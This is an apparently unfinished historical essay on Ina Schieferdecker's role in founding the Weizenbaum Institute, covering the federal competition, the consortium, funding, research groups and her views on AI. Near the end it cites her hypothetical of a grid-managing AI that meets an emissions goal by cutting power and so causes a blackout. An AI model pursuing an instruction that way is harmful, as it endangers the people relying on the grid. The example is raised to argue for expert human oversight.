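# Ina Schieferdecker and the founding of the Weizenbaum Institute for the Networked Society

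## The competition for a German internet institute and the choice of founding directors, 2014 to 2017

The Weizenbaum Institute for the Networked Society in Berlin studies how digital technology changes society, including work, politics, law and public debate. It grew out of a national competition, which a consortium of seven universities and research institutes from Berlin and Potsdam won in May 2017. Germany's Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) began funding it that September. Its founding directors were the computer scientist Ina Schieferdecker, the communication scholar Martin Emmer and the law professor Axel Metzger. They led the institute until 1 April 2019.

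The government had planned the institute before anyone in Berlin bid for it, and someone other than Schieferdecker coordinated the winning bid, so the title "founding director" can overstate her role in its founding.

### The mandate and the call

An eleven-member commission from research, business and civil society, which the BMBF had appointed to assess the Weizenbaum Institute, traced the institute's mandate to the governing parties' coalition agreement and the government's digital strategy (Kommission zur Evaluierung des Weizenbaum-Instituts, *Evaluierung des Weizenbaum-Instituts für die vernetzte Gesellschaft*, 2020). The institute takes up one bullet point in that strategy, the Bundesregierung's *Digitale Agenda* (2014). The government undertook to finance a research institute that would study the ethical, legal, economic and participatory aspects of the internet and digitalization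 across disciplines, and that would draw on research strengths Germany already had. The bullet point gives no location, budget or date, and working out the details fell to the BMBF.

Research minister Johanna Wanka opened the competition on 16 September 2015, and the call appeared in the federal gazette the next day, according to a newsletter from the Düsseldorf chamber of commerce (IHK Düsseldorf, 2015). Universities, non-university research institutes, and alliances of the two could apply. Her ministry, the BMBF, offered up to €50 million over the first five years and asked first for short outlines, due by 29 February 2016.

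How much did the ministry prescribe? The evaluation commission describes the call as deliberately open, with no blueprint for structure or content. That is a fair description of the structure and a slightly generous one of the content. Hagen (2015), in *Förderinfo vom 23.09.2015*, a funding bulletin for researchers in Saxony-Anhalt, reproduced a long extract from the call, and in it the BMBF named five clusters of topics that the institute should address "in particular":

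- access, privacy and self-determination
- governance, regulation and legal questions
- value creation, work and innovation
- education, skills and knowledge
- democracy, participation and civic engagement

The topics on the ministry's list were broad enough to cover almost any social research on the internet, so applicants still had to find their own questions. But the list already included "self-determination", which became the guiding idea of the institute's first research programme.

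The BMBF also suggested interdisciplinary groups of postdoctoral researchers, supported by established scholars, as a possible way to train young academics. It expressly welcomed joint bids from several institutions in one region. The Berlin institute later had both features. Besides research, the ministry wanted the new institute to bring its findings into politics, business and society, act as a contact point for other researchers, and perhaps build up a shared pool of data.

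In its call, the BMBF wanted an institute that would complement Germany's many existing information technology institutes, where engineers built networks and software. The new institute was to examine how technology and society affect each other, so a computer scientist in its leadership, as Schieferdecker later was, would have an important but not central role.

### Five finalists and an outside jury

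By June 2016 the BMBF had picked five of the consortia that had submitted outlines, from Berlin, Munich, Hanover, Bochum and Karlsruhe, to write full proposals. In *Bayern weiter im Rennen um ein Deutsches Internet-Institut* (2016), the Bayerische Staatsregierung welcomed the selection and described its plan for a visibly distinct institute at the Bavarian Academy of Sciences in Munich, with universities from across the state attached. The academy already had a Munich Center for Internet Research, founded in December 2015, three months after the call.

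Bochum's bid also rested on a new centre, the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS). *Digitales NRW* (2017), a press invitation from North Rhine-Westphalia's science ministry, presented CAIS as the distinguishing feature of the state's application. Four universities and the Grimme Institute, a media organisation, ran CAIS with up to €5 million from the state, and it opened in February 2017, during the competition. The Karlsruhe bid, like Berlin's, was an alliance of existing institutions. *Using Synergies* (2017), from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), lists nine, including KIT itself, an ethics centre in Tübingen, an economic research institute and a museum of art and media.

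These were serious competitors backed by state governments. On the day of the decision, the Karlsruhe partners announced that they would keep working together, with support from the state of Baden-Württemberg. The German version of their statement, KIT's *Synergien nutzen* (2017), adds that the jury rated their concept as excellent. This claim comes from the losing side, but if it is accurate, Berlin may have won only narrowly.

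The jury came from outside the ministry. In *A German Internet Institute* (2017), an interview on the eve of the announcement, DW's interviewer named four members: Viktor Mayer-Schönberger of Oxford, Urs Gasser of Harvard, Katharina Borchert of the software company Mozilla, and Constanze Kurz of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. The interviewer thought the panel leaned towards law. Christina Brüning, the ministry's spokeswoman, disagreed and said the BMBF had looked for experts in each field concerned, including information technology and internet business.

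On 23 May 2017 the BMBF announced that Berlin had won. The Kommission zur Evaluierung des Weizenbaum-Instituts gave the fullest account of the reasons almost three years later. It said the decisive points were the standing of the people and institutions involved and a clear guiding vision. The jury also found that the bid dealt adequately with knowledge transfer and the training of young researchers, and it liked the flexibility of the proposed structure. The bidders planned to fill directors' posts with newly appointed professors, so that appointments could bring in new ideas and the institute would depend less on the profile of individual scholars. The commission thought this might be an advantage in such a fast-changing field.

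Mayer-Schönberger sat on both the jury and the evaluation commission. The commission therefore had a member who knew first-hand how the decision was made but was not a detached observer of it.

Judging by the last of the jury's reasons, the bid won partly because it did not depend on particular people. Each of the five universities in the consortium was to create a new professorship. The holders of those chairs and one representative from each of the two non-university institutes would form the permanent board. Braincity Berlin's *German Internet Institute opens in Berlin* (2017) mentions that the directorships would be advertised internationally. The founding directors' task was to run the institute until the permanent board could take over.

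### Who put the winning bid together

The consortium consisted of Berlin's four universities (Freie Universität, Humboldt-Universität, Technische Universität and Universität der Künste), the University of Potsdam, the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems (FOKUS) and the Berlin Social Science Center (WZB). The WZB coordinated the consortium. According to Freie Universität Berlin's press release on the decision, *German Internet Institute* (2017), Jeanette Hofmann coordinated the proposal. She was a professor of internet policy and headed a WZB project group on that subject.

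Hofmann was an obvious choice for it. A political scientist, she had studied the rules of the internet since the mid-1990s, when few German households were online, and had been a civil-society member of the German delegation to a United Nations summit on the information society in Tunis. In *Who Rules the Internet?* (2017), a profile published by Freie Universität Berlin the following month, she insisted that people can shape the internet and are not simply at its mercy. In the press release, she similarly said that the new institute aimed to accompany the transformation of society and point out where people could still steer it, which would strengthen civic participation and democratic self-determination.

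No known document shows that Schieferdecker helped write the bid. The press release mentions her only as a member of the future founding board, and the evaluation commission does not connect her with the proposal. She may well have contributed, since both of her employers belonged to the consortium, but that is a guess. *Education and Research in the Context of Digital Transformation*, published in dotmagazine, calls her "one of the co-founders" of the institute. This is accurate for the work of setting it up from 2017, but it is not evidence of what she did before then.

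### Three directors from three disciplines

Schieferdecker came to the institute as an engineer. She held the chair in quality engineering of open distributed systems at Technische Universität Berlin. Such systems consist of software whose parts run on many connected machines, often from different makers, and must work together. Quality engineering covers the methods for specifying what the systems should do and testing whether they do it. Berlin Science Week's short biography, *Ina Schieferdecker*, also includes urban data platforms, open data, and the link between digitalization and sustainability among her research interests. It lists the German Prize for Software Quality and the Alfried Krupp von Bohlen und Halbach Award for Young Professors among her awards.

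Her second post was at Fraunhofer FOKUS, an applied research institute that has helped companies and public authorities with digital projects since 1988. Fraunhofer describes its services as ranging from feasibility studies to working prototypes, and the institute has about 460 employees. Berlin University Alliance's *Researching the Digital Revolution*, an article published in June 2017, after the decision, describes Schieferdecker as head of the institute. *Ina Schieferdecker*, an author page in the United Nations University's magazine Our World, calls her "Co-Director", which is more precise because she shared the post with a colleague.

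Schieferdecker's background in making systems work for outside clients set her apart from the other two. Emmer was a professor of media and communication studies at Freie Universität. Metzger held a chair in civil law and intellectual property at Humboldt-Universität and was working on the idea that people who use "free" online services pay with their data. The Berlin University Alliance called Schieferdecker the technology expert among the three. She accepted the label and described her job as reminding colleagues, as a technologist, that people make technology.

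The consortium did not explain in its announcement why it had chosen these three. They came from three different disciplines and from the three largest of Berlin's four universities, and Schieferdecker's second post meant that Fraunhofer was represented too. The WZB, which had coordinated the bid, had no founding director, and neither did Potsdam or the Universität der Künste. The selection looks like a balance between institutions as much as a choice of individuals, and both considerations probably played a part in Schieferdecker's appointment.

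### The money

The BMBF offered up to €50 million for the first five years, about €10 million a year, but did not grant all of it at once. Funding initially ran for three years, with a possible two-year extension, and the evaluation commission reported in March 2020 that the ministry had so far approved €30 million. A second five-year phase could follow this start-up phase, for a maximum of ten years, but nobody had yet set a budget for it.

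The Berlin University Alliance article of June 2017 wrongly gives the institute's funding as "up to 50 million euros a year". The ministry had offered €50 million in total for the first five years.

The states of Berlin and Brandenburg also agreed to finance the five new professorships over the long term. Berlin paid for the building and office furnishings at Hardenbergstraße 32 in the Charlottenburg district, at a cost of €5.2 million according to the Berlin University Alliance's *Guidelines for the Digital Transformation* (2017).

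The federal government expected advice in return. Brüning said one of the institute's main mandates was to transfer research into politics. Matthews (2017), in *Universities combine to steer German internet policy*, placed the institute within a fairly interventionist German approach to the internet, while the government was also pressing ahead with a law to fine social networks for leaving illegal content online.

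### The opening and the name

Federal funding began on 15 September 2017 and the founding ceremony took place on 21 September, so sources give two founding dates. The directors had wanted to open before the federal election, which was held three days after the ceremony. Wanka and Michael Müller, Berlin's governing mayor, attended the ceremony in the concert hall of the Universität der Künste. Schieferdecker gave an opening address and presented the research programme with Emmer and Metzger.

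The institute's new name, which honours Joseph Weizenbaum, was also announced at the ceremony. Until then the project had been called the "Internet-Institut für die vernetzte Gesellschaft" (internet institute for the networked society). Weizenbaum (1923–2008) was a German-American computer scientist, born in Berlin, whose family fled Nazi Germany in the 1930s. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements back into questions, and he was troubled by how readily people confided in it. He became one of the best-known critics of his own field and warned that the power to decide must stay with human beings.

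Wanka told the audience that Weizenbaum had been "both expert and professional doubter". Jutta Allmendinger, the president of the WZB, had already invoked Weizenbaum's philosophy in May, in the press release on the consortium's victory, so the name was not a last-minute idea. There is no sign that Schieferdecker suggested it.

The institute was still mostly a plan when it opened that day. It was to have around 100 researchers, including five professors, 40 doctoral candidates, 20 postdocs and 20 visiting fellows, but the first job advertisements had only just gone online. In the opening address, Schieferdecker urged applicants, partners and critics to come forward "right away, if you can!"

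## What Schieferdecker said the institute was for

Schieferdecker explained the institute's purpose in interviews and speeches between June 2017 and January 2019. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Annual Report 2017–2018* lists four talks from the first eight months of that period whose titles are little more than the institute's name. Most of what she said about its aims survives in remarks of a sentence or two selected by journalists. She spoke for the institute in some of these remarks and only for herself in others.

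### Technology that people make

Schieferdecker pointed out in June 2017 that people make technology, which gave the institute a role beyond measuring technology's effects and suggesting ways of coping with them. If digital technology results from decisions by engineers, companies and governments, they could decide differently, and researchers can work out what the alternatives are. For instance, the builders of a city's traffic platform decide whether it stores each person's journeys or only the number of people on each route. Lawmakers can correct that choice later, but usually at greater cost.

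The June article from the Berlin University Alliance that included her remark also said, in the writer's words rather than hers, that the institute would take an active part in shaping the digital transformation. Schieferdecker made the point herself in January 2019, when she told dotmagazine that technical people like her were looking at how to shape digital technology so that it fits democratic principles. The underlying belief was common in the consortium, and Jeanette Hofmann, who had coordinated the bid, shared it. Schieferdecker added an engineer's interest in changing the technology itself as well as the rules for its use.

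In a March 2018 speech at a Protestant conference centre in Bavaria, summarized in the Evangelische Akademie Tutzing's *Arbeit 4.0* (2018), Schieferdecker called digitalization irreversible and said it affected everyone. By her figures, 1% of the world's population had internet access in 1995 and 50% in 2017, with 89% in North America but only 30% in Africa. These figures do not quite support "everyone", unless she also meant indirect effects. She thought the spread of digital technology was settled but its design was still open, so the speech does not contradict her 2017 remark.

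### Benefits without a loss of control

Schieferdecker expected digitalization to make life easier, safer and more sustainable. She told the Berlin University Alliance that the institute's task was to secure these benefits without giving up privacy, ethical standards or people's self-determination. She wanted people to keep control "as citizens".

The word "citizens" matters because Metzger's research on data as payment began with customers, who may want compensation when a service is poor. Dissatisfied customers can cancel a contract, but citizens also depend on systems they cannot opt out of, such as a tax office's, and they can demand rules that bind everyone. At the opening in September 2017, Schieferdecker accordingly called for guidelines to prevent harmful developments, though she did not say what they should contain.

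According to the Evangelische Akademie Tutzing, Schieferdecker said in her March 2018 speech that the foremost goal was to let people lead a self-determined life in the digital age, and that there was often only a fine line between benefit and harm. Because data were so important, she said, society now had to decide which should be digital commons, or open data, which anyone may use. It also had to advance the public debate on safeguards and regulation. She thought this ethical task was getting too little attention.

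Open data and privacy can conflict. A city can publish a bus timetable without harming anyone, but records of individual journeys, which would help it plan routes, can reveal where a person lives and works. Engineers alone cannot decide which data should belong to everyone.

The directors jointly said they wanted to protect self-determination, which the Weizenbaum Institute defined in 2018 as the ability of individuals and groups to see what they could do, to make use of those possibilities and to shape them. Consent alone does not meet this definition, because someone who clicks "agree" without knowing of any alternative has consented without seeing what else they could do.

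### Sovereignty in the networked society

By January 2019 Schieferdecker was using a different word, "sovereignty". She told dotmagazine that the institute's general topic was "sovereignty in the networked society", and that researchers examined it at the individual, organizational, and national or international levels. She did not define the term or give examples, so the following is an interpretation.

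For an individual, sovereignty would mean understanding what digital services do and having a real choice about using them. An organization, such as a hospital or a city administration, is sovereign if it can change suppliers and get its own data out of a system. National sovereignty depends on whether a state can enforce its laws on services that companies run from abroad. Sovereignty also has an international level, because many of these services cross borders and states can often regulate them only together.

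Greater sovereignty at one level need not help the others. If a government forces companies to store data within the country, the state gains control, but the people whose data is stored may gain nothing, and may be worse off if the authorities can now read more of it. A company that keeps tight control of its data is more sovereign, but this may leave its customers with less control. Schieferdecker did not say which level should come first. She may have put the individual first, since she emphasized citizens and a self-determined life elsewhere.

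The directors' guiding question covered "individual and societal self-determination", which leaves out organizations. "Sovereignty" also sounds more political than "self-determination", since German politicians often use it to mean independence from foreign technology companies. Schieferdecker may simply have found it a handy English word in a short video interview. The institute kept using the word. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Design must come to the table!* (2021) mentions that the design researcher Bianca Herlo was leading a research group on inequality and digital sovereignty that year. Her group had planned a symposium called "Practicing Sovereignty", with "digital involvement" in its subtitle, which is closer to participation than to national independence.

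### Who was to do the research, and who was to use it

Schieferdecker wanted engineers to work inside teams of lawyers and social scientists. She thought this set the institute apart from other internet institutes, where she saw specialists in law, politics or communication working separately. The argument for mixed teams follows from her view of technology. A lawyer can say what a system must not do, and a social scientist can find out how people use it, but the team also needs someone who knows whether a better version can be built. An engineer who joins only at the end can do little more than carry out the others' decisions or tell them that their plan won't work.

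She also told the Berlin University Alliance that the institute should become "a central point of contact" for every question about digitalization, which she called an ambitious agenda. The ministry's call had asked only for a contact point for other researchers. Her goal was probably too ambitious if "central" meant that everyone would turn to Berlin first, because Germany already had several centres for internet research. By 2018 some of them were network partners of the Weizenbaum Institute, including CAIS, the centre behind Bochum's losing bid. The institute could therefore be a central contact in a more modest sense, by passing questions on to the right experts.

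Schieferdecker told dotmagazine that cooperation between science and industry was "heavily needed", because science can only open up and reflect on the available options, while industry has the duty to put them into operation. She knew the difficulties of this step from her work at Fraunhofer FOKUS. This division of labour considerably limits her first aim, because the institute would help to shape technology by showing what is possible, while others would build and run it.

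This arrangement has a gap, because companies choose among options partly by profit. Schieferdecker said in the same interview that economic interests were driving digital change. A design that protects privacy but earns less could go unused. If citizens are to keep control, someone other than industry must have a say in the choice, through regulation, public procurement or public pressure. Advising government and educating the public are therefore important to her plan, although she did not draw the connection herself.

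Speaking about education, she said that even her computer science students, who already had a basic grasp of the subject, found it hard to discuss the dramatic changes ahead and their own responsibility for them. She said people in almost every area of work and life needed that basic understanding, and that she met people in public administration who "really strongly need" it. Civil servants buy digital systems and apply the rules for them, so it can be expensive if they don't understand them. In February 2018 she had taken part in a conference on the digital future of public administration at the Federal Administration Office.

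As a remedy, she proposed more courses and teaching materials for the general public. She did not think digital devices would improve education by themselves, and said many people had overestimated their effect. She left the question of how to balance online and other teaching to other experts. Because she phrased the wish for more courses and materials as a personal one ("I want to help ensure"), it is weaker evidence of the institute's official purpose than her statements about sovereignty or the mixed teams.

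### Digital technology and sustainable development

Schieferdecker mentioned sustainability in all four of these interviews and speeches, from June 2017 onwards. In March 2018 she said that people had to consider digitalization and sustainability together. In January 2019 she said her current research interest was how digital change could help achieve the Sustainable Development Goals. The United Nations (UN) adopted these 17 goals, which range from ending poverty to protecting the climate, in 2015 and aims to reach them by 2030. She told dotmagazine that the UN should become more aware of the opportunities and risks of digital change, and that social and ecological interests had to be combined with the economic interests behind this change.

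Schieferdecker could also pursue this aim as a member of the German Advisory Council on Global Change (WBGU), a group of scholars who advise the federal government. Its other members included the climate researcher Hans Joachim Schellnhuber and the economist Karen Pittel. The WBGU (2019) listed her directorship of the Weizenbaum Institute alongside her other posts in its report on the digital future.

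The council's argument closely resembles hers. The WBGU's *Transformation unserer Welt im Digitalen Zeitalter* (transformation of our world in the digital age) proposed using the momentum of digitalization to push the economy and society towards sustainability, and considered the risks if nobody guided the technological revolution properly. In the 2019 report the WBGU also called for a United Nations Privacy Convention, which would be binding international law with common minimum standards for protecting privacy and common procedures for enforcing them. The convention is an example of what sovereignty at the international level could involve, because states would jointly bind themselves in order to protect individuals.

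The council's members wrote these texts together, so the texts show a programme that Schieferdecker supported but not which ideas were hers. The two institutions overlapped in practice. The Weizenbaum Institute listed the council as a network partner and included a 2018 council paper she had co-written among her research group's publications.

Sustainability was at first more Schieferdecker's theme than a shared one at the institute. The guiding question of 2018 was about self-determination and did not mention sustainability. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Research for the Networked Society* now states that the aim of its research is to strengthen both. Schieferdecker had argued for that combination early, but no document shows that the institute adopted it because of her.

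### What the other directors and the ministry emphasized

Emmer was mainly concerned with politics. He told the Berlin University Alliance that uncertainty about digital matters often hampered policymakers, and gave copyright reform and hate comments on Facebook as current examples. He wanted the institute to give policymakers a transparent, scientific basis for decisions. He also valued its permanence, because he thought no small study could settle how a democracy can function in a digital society.

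Metzger's stated aim was the most academic of the three. He wanted a "holistic view of digitalization", which he expected to open a completely new area of knowledge.

The ministry's spokeswoman, Christina Brüning, said the research would not stay in an ivory tower and should help politicians make better, more targeted decisions, Matthews reported. At the opening, research minister Johanna Wanka hoped for a scientific foundation for public debate and policy. But she spoke first about digitalization as a huge opportunity for the economy, and only then about the legal, ethical and social challenges.

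All of them agreed that the questions were too complex for one discipline and that the findings should reach people outside universities. Emmer and the ministry wanted the research chiefly to change political decisions, while Metzger wanted it chiefly to change scholarly understanding. Schieferdecker wanted it to influence the technology as well, and she talked more than the others about industry and sustainability. These differences may be smaller than they look, since each director got only a few sentences in the article and a journalist may have picked the ones that suited each discipline. By October 2018 all three directors had signed a preface to the annual report that promised to develop "options for shaping digital change", so they shared that aim by then.

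### Basic research that has to be useful

Schieferdecker called the Weizenbaum Institute "a basic research institute". Basic research seeks to understand something without a particular product or client in mind, so it is not obvious that such an institute should also help shape technology and advise the government. The directors' answer was a model that combined basic research on practical problems, a search for concrete solutions in which outsiders could take part, and public dialogue.

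There is a good case for combining basic research with policy advice, because practical disputes often depend on questions that nobody has answered in principle. Whether personal data can count as payment is a basic question of contract law, and the European Union was also debating it while drafting a directive on contracts for digital content. Metzger and colleagues published a statement on the proposal in 2018. The institute would have had little of its own to say without doing basic research, but its answer might have come after the law was finished if it had done nothing else.

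Part of the difficulty is time. A doctoral thesis takes years, while a minister may want an answer within weeks, and staff have less time for research when they write briefings. The funding made this harder, because the BMBF paid for the institute, hoped to use its findings and required a successful evaluation after three years before it would continue its support. This gave researchers a reason to choose topics that produce visible results quickly, and perhaps to criticise government policy less, though nothing here shows that they did so. The wish to shape technology creates another risk, because people who have helped to design a system are less impartial when they assess it.

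Two of the directors set limits on the institute's work that ease the problem. Emmer said that the institute would advise and would mostly keep out of everyday politics. Schieferdecker left building and running systems to industry. These limits keep researchers from becoming lobbyists or suppliers, but they leave open how an institute should divide its time between developing a theory of self-determination and answering a question from a ministry.

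## The first research programme and Schieferdecker's own groups

The question guiding all of the institute's first research groups was how digitalization makes it harder for individuals and societies to decide for themselves, how they can still do so, and what they need for that.

German private law lets people bind themselves by contract on the assumption that they decide freely. A driver who lets an insurer track the car in return for a lower premium has signed a valid contract, but the choice is less free if every other insurer wants the same data or charges much more. In 2018, the Weizenbaum Institute described the dilemma of whether the law should adapt to such changes or defend the free individual on whom it has always been based, but did not resolve it.

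The programme had six research areas and 20 groups. The table gives one question from each area, taken from the institute's first report and from the Weizenbaum Institute's *Annual Report 2018–2019*.

| Research area | Groups | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Work, innovation and value creation | 3 | Do digital assistance systems in factories reduce skilled workers' autonomy? |
| Contracts and responsibilities on digital markets | 3 | Can simple icons help people understand what happens to their data before they consent? |
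| Knowledge, education and social inequality | 5 | Can social media help refugees take part in society? |
| Democracy, participation and the public sphere | 4 | When do people step in if an online discussion turns uncivil? |
| Governance and norm-setting | 3 | How does regulation change when states use software to predict who will reoffend? |
| Technological change | 2 | How do warnings on mobile phones affect people's sense of security? |

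Some groups' work was much closer to the guiding question than others'. The research on privacy icons clearly concerned self-determination. Group 5, in the same area, studied how companies develop business models from data, which affects people's freedom to decide only indirectly. The question was broad enough to include specialists from seven institutions, but their results would be hard to combine into one answer.

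The programme was a collective product, as the ministry's call and Hofmann's work on the bid suggest. Group 5's researchers mentioned in 2018 that one of their questions came from the bid, so at least part of the detailed agenda predated the directors' term. According to the Kommission zur Evaluierung des Weizenbaum-Instituts, the directors decided on the programme's further development with the principal investigators, the professors and senior researchers who oversaw the groups. Of the 14 principal investigators in the first year, seven, including Schieferdecker, had two groups.

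### Mixed groups and shared themes

A typical group had a postdoctoral leader and two to four doctoral students, if possible from different disciplines. Group 17, which studied trust in systems without a central operator, such as Bitcoin, had doctoral students from law, computer science, sociology and economics. One of its first projects was about storing data on blockchains, which are shared records that are very hard to alter. That protects payments from tampering, but it can conflict with European data protection law, which often gives people a right to have their data deleted. The group had finished the project and published its results by September 2019.

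Group 2 began work only in September 2018, a year after the institute opened, and group 3 started later still. From June 2018 every group had workspace in the same building. Two groups presented their plans to the others at each monthly coffee talk.

Researchers from different groups also met to work on three cross-cutting themes:

- autonomous systems and self-determination
- security and openness
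- digitalization and sustainability

The first of these produced the clearest results. After a series of lectures, its members recommended speaking of "automated" rather than "autonomous" systems. They thought "autonomous" was vague and politically loaded, and that a manufacturer who calls a car autonomous may find it easier to avoid responsibility for what the car does. They also argued that researchers should ask who gains and who loses autonomy, not only whether society as a whole gains or loses it. If software assigns the shifts in a warehouse, for example, managers may gain control while workers lose it.

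Members of the security theme mostly clarified terms and heard talks on subjects including predictive policing and a 17-year-old who had compiled data on members of parliament.

In the sustainability theme, researchers mapped the links between digital technology and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They also helped build the "automation demystification discourse machine", a physical installation that playfully explains algorithms, and presented it at the Bits & Bäume (bits and trees) conference in 2018. Six research groups took part, including both of Schieferdecker's, as did the WBGU, the advisory council she belonged to. Given these links and her interest in sustainability, she probably had some influence, but the institute credited the groups without naming her.

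### Responsibility and the Internet of Things

In Schieferdecker and Steffen's *Let's Talk AI with Ina Schieferdecker*, an interview for a 2024 computer science conference, she said she had led two research groups at the institute. As their principal investigator, she was responsible for their direction, while a postdoctoral researcher headed each group.

Stefan Ullrich, who has a doctorate in computer science and a master's degree in philosophy, headed group 6, "Responsibility and the Internet of Things". The Internet of Things consists of objects, from factory machines to doorbells, that collect data with sensors and exchange it over a network. The group started from the philosopher Hans Jonas's 1979 work on responsibility for technology and argued that engineers' responsibility grows with their power to create. It planned to study this responsibility in factories, cities, consumer products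 and citizen-run projects.

Three doctoral students worked on different parts of it. Jacob Kröger, an industrial engineer, asked what seemingly harmless sensor data can reveal. An electricity meter, for instance, records only consumption, but frequent readings can show when someone gets up or goes away. Andrea Hamm, a communication scholar, studied the opportunities and risks of sensors in cities. The lawyer Hans-Christian Gräfe doubted that the German Civil Code could settle every question of liability for networked devices. If a connected smoke alarm fails after a software update, the manufacturer, the network operator and the owner may all have contributed.

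With groups 4 and 5, the group also designed a "knowledge hypercube", a tool for comparing the questions that researchers from different disciplines ask about the same simple act, such as unlocking a rental bicycle with a phone. The idea is modest but central to the programme, because researchers need to know each other's questions before they can answer them.

The group's original aim was too ambitious. In 2018 it announced a comprehensive analysis of how people talk about the Internet of Things, covering who coined the term, who takes part in the debate and how journalists report on it. A year later the Weizenbaum Institute still listed these as questions the group would like to explore.

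Schieferdecker plausibly influenced the choice of subject, since her research interests included data platforms for cities. Ullrich had more influence on the group's teaching project, the Turing Bus, a mobile programme that he helped to design. It introduces school students to computer science and encourages them to express their political opinions.

### Criticality of AI-based systems

Group 20 belonged to the programme from the start. It presented its plans to the other groups in April 2018 as "Criticality of Software-based Systems", and by the second annual report the institute had changed "Software-based" to "AI-based". The institute gave no reason, but the new name suited the work better because the 2018 description was already mostly about AI. The institute later added group 21, which began in March 2020 and studied how digitalization changes the production of knowledge, according to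 the Weizenbaum-Institut's *Jahresbericht 2019 / 2020*.

Engineers usually call a system critical if its failure could do serious harm, as with the software that controls a car's brakes. Neither of the group's first two yearly descriptions defines "criticality", but the group started from society's dependence on such systems. It widened the list of things to check beyond safety, reliability, efficiency and security to include the ethics of how people and machines interact and the social and political consequences. On this view, a program that never crashes can still do serious harm, for example by treating one group of people worse than another.

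Diana Serbanescu, who headed the group, came from Schieferdecker's own field. She had written her doctoral thesis on testing the software in devices such as car controls and had worked on testing at Fraunhofer FOKUS. She had also studied performance. The group was less interdisciplinary than the programme intended, as its first two doctoral students, Gunay Kazimzade and Martin Schüßler, were both computer scientists.

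By September 2019 the group had four main student projects:

- Kazimzade studied bias in AI, especially in educational software.
- Schüßler asked how understandable an algorithm's decisions must be before people have good reason to trust it.
- Milagros Miceli examined, in a master's thesis in social science, how automated systems for classifying images exercise power, and what part the people who work with the data play in this.
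- Theofanis Vassiliou-Gioles worked on quality assurance for software whose makers update it continually.

In a 2024 interview, Schieferdecker said the group had explored bias, trustworthiness, resource efficiency and working conditions. The first two topics match the four doctoral projects well. Miceli's thesis came close to the topic of working conditions, and Schieferdecker cited "The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence", a 2022 magazine article that Miceli wrote with Adrienne Williams and Timnit Gebru. None of the four projects was about resource use, although the group named sustainability among its core topics.

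Vassiliou-Gioles's project is the easiest to connect with Schieferdecker, because her chair was in quality engineering. Serbanescu pursued her own, more artistic interests, including a project that combined AI with body theatre to explore ideas for a sustainable future.

#### An example from education

Kazimzade's topic shows how the group's questions are connected. She asked whether software that adapts to each learner promotes or endangers inclusion and diversity in education.

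Suppose a program chooses each pupil's next maths exercise by comparing the pupil with earlier users. One girl recently learned German and reads word problems slowly. Most earlier users spoke German at home, and among them slow answers usually meant weak maths. The program therefore gives her easier exercises, and she falls behind in a subject she is good at. An ordinary software test might miss this, because the program runs reliably and its predictions are right for most pupils.

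Giving everyone the same exercises would not be a good solution, because a better program could have helped the pupil by using simpler wording. In the 2024 interview, Schieferdecker said that AI in education has to be customized and necessarily uses biases from its data. She objected to bias that is unintended or conflicts with people's ethical values, and said that fairness always depends on those values. If she is right, someone must decide what the school owes pupils who are still learning German before engineers can make the maths program fair.

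Schüßler's question applies when the girl's teacher looks at the result. A prediction alone, such as a 40% chance that she will solve harder problems, doesn't help the teacher much. If the program shows that it chose easier exercises because she answered slowly, the teacher can recognize the mistake and correct it. An explanation is therefore useful only if it gives the person in charge something to check.

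Schieferdecker thought that how strictly such a program should be tested depends more on what people use it for than on the technology. She distinguished AI that supports one student's learning from AI that assesses a group of students or an entire university. A teacher can correct a badly chosen exercise the next day, but a wrong assessment of a university could affect thousands of people and be much harder to undo. She thought the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter rules for riskier uses, was right to distinguish levels of criticality, but she was not convinced by its technical details.

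In 2019 such problems were still largely in the future. Romy Hilbig and André Renz of group 5 analysed the services of 313 European educational technology companies and interviewed 28 of them. Most used learners' data only for simple statistics, such as when and how often people studied, and hardly any used AI. Kazimzade was therefore early enough to influence how companies would build AI systems for education, but she may have had few such systems to study in German schools.

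The group's first two yearly descriptions contain questions and methods but no findings, as might be expected when doctoral theses take years. In autumn 2020 the directors wrote in the Weizenbaum-Institut's report that most of its roughly sixty doctoral candidates were nearing the end of their theses, and that they expected many results over the next two years. Schieferdecker, who had helped to set the group's questions, had left the board in November 2019, before most of the results were due.

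### Schieferdecker's view of AI in 2024

In her conversation with Steffen, Schieferdecker said that her perspective on AI had shifted when she co-founded the institute. As a student she had learned Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules, and found the AI of that time too narrow. At Fraunhofer FOKUS she and her colleagues used AI as a tool, for instance to analyse medical data and improve software tests. At the Weizenbaum Institute she began to examine how it affects society.

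She gave this account about seven years after the founding, and the institute was probably not the only cause. The WBGU was also working on the digital future in those years, and its 2019 report treated AI as a key technology. But her account is consistent with her group's work, which already included research on bias and trust in AI by 2018.

Three of her views from 2024 continue that work. She wanted people to stay in charge of key decisions, and gave the example of an AI system that helps run a power grid. If its task is to cut carbon dioxide emissions, switching off power production may look like a logical solution, although a blackout can be catastrophic. The system would have followed its instruction, but the instruction left out a danger that any engineer at the grid company would know about, so she wanted experts to take part in such decisions. She also expected explanations to matter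 less as AI became part of everyday life, except where a person has the final say.

She did not say which decisions count as key, and she thought people still had to work out how experts should check and correct an AI system's proposals. This gap is serious because someone who has to approve hundreds of proposals a day will probably approve most of them without checking, and so have little real control over the decisions.

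Schieferdecker also wanted to bring powerful AI under public control because she worried that only companies had it. She wanted outsiders to be able to use and analyse these systems, and she hoped that open models and transparency about training data would help prevent harmful bias. Companies could still build their own products on this shared basis. She compared AI to electricity and transport, which societies have learned to manage with rules and institutions as well as technology. Researchers can examine an open model more easily, but once anyone can copy it, a public authority has less power over how people use it. Schieferdecker did not consider opening up language models risky.

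Schieferdecker opposed a moratorium on AI because she thought development would continue regardless, which leaves open whether a pause would be desirable. Instead, she wanted critical research to accompany the use of AI, and society and policymakers to reflect on it too. This alternative depends on the public control she was also asking for, because researchers who discover that a system does harm usually cannot make its owner change it or switch it off.

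## Building the institute, handing it over, and what evaluators found

Schieferdecker, Emmer and Metzger had about 18 months to turn a funded plan into a working institute. They built it quickly, but its staff had seven employers. Many of the weaknesses evaluators later found came more from that structure than from anything the directors did.

### What the founding directors built

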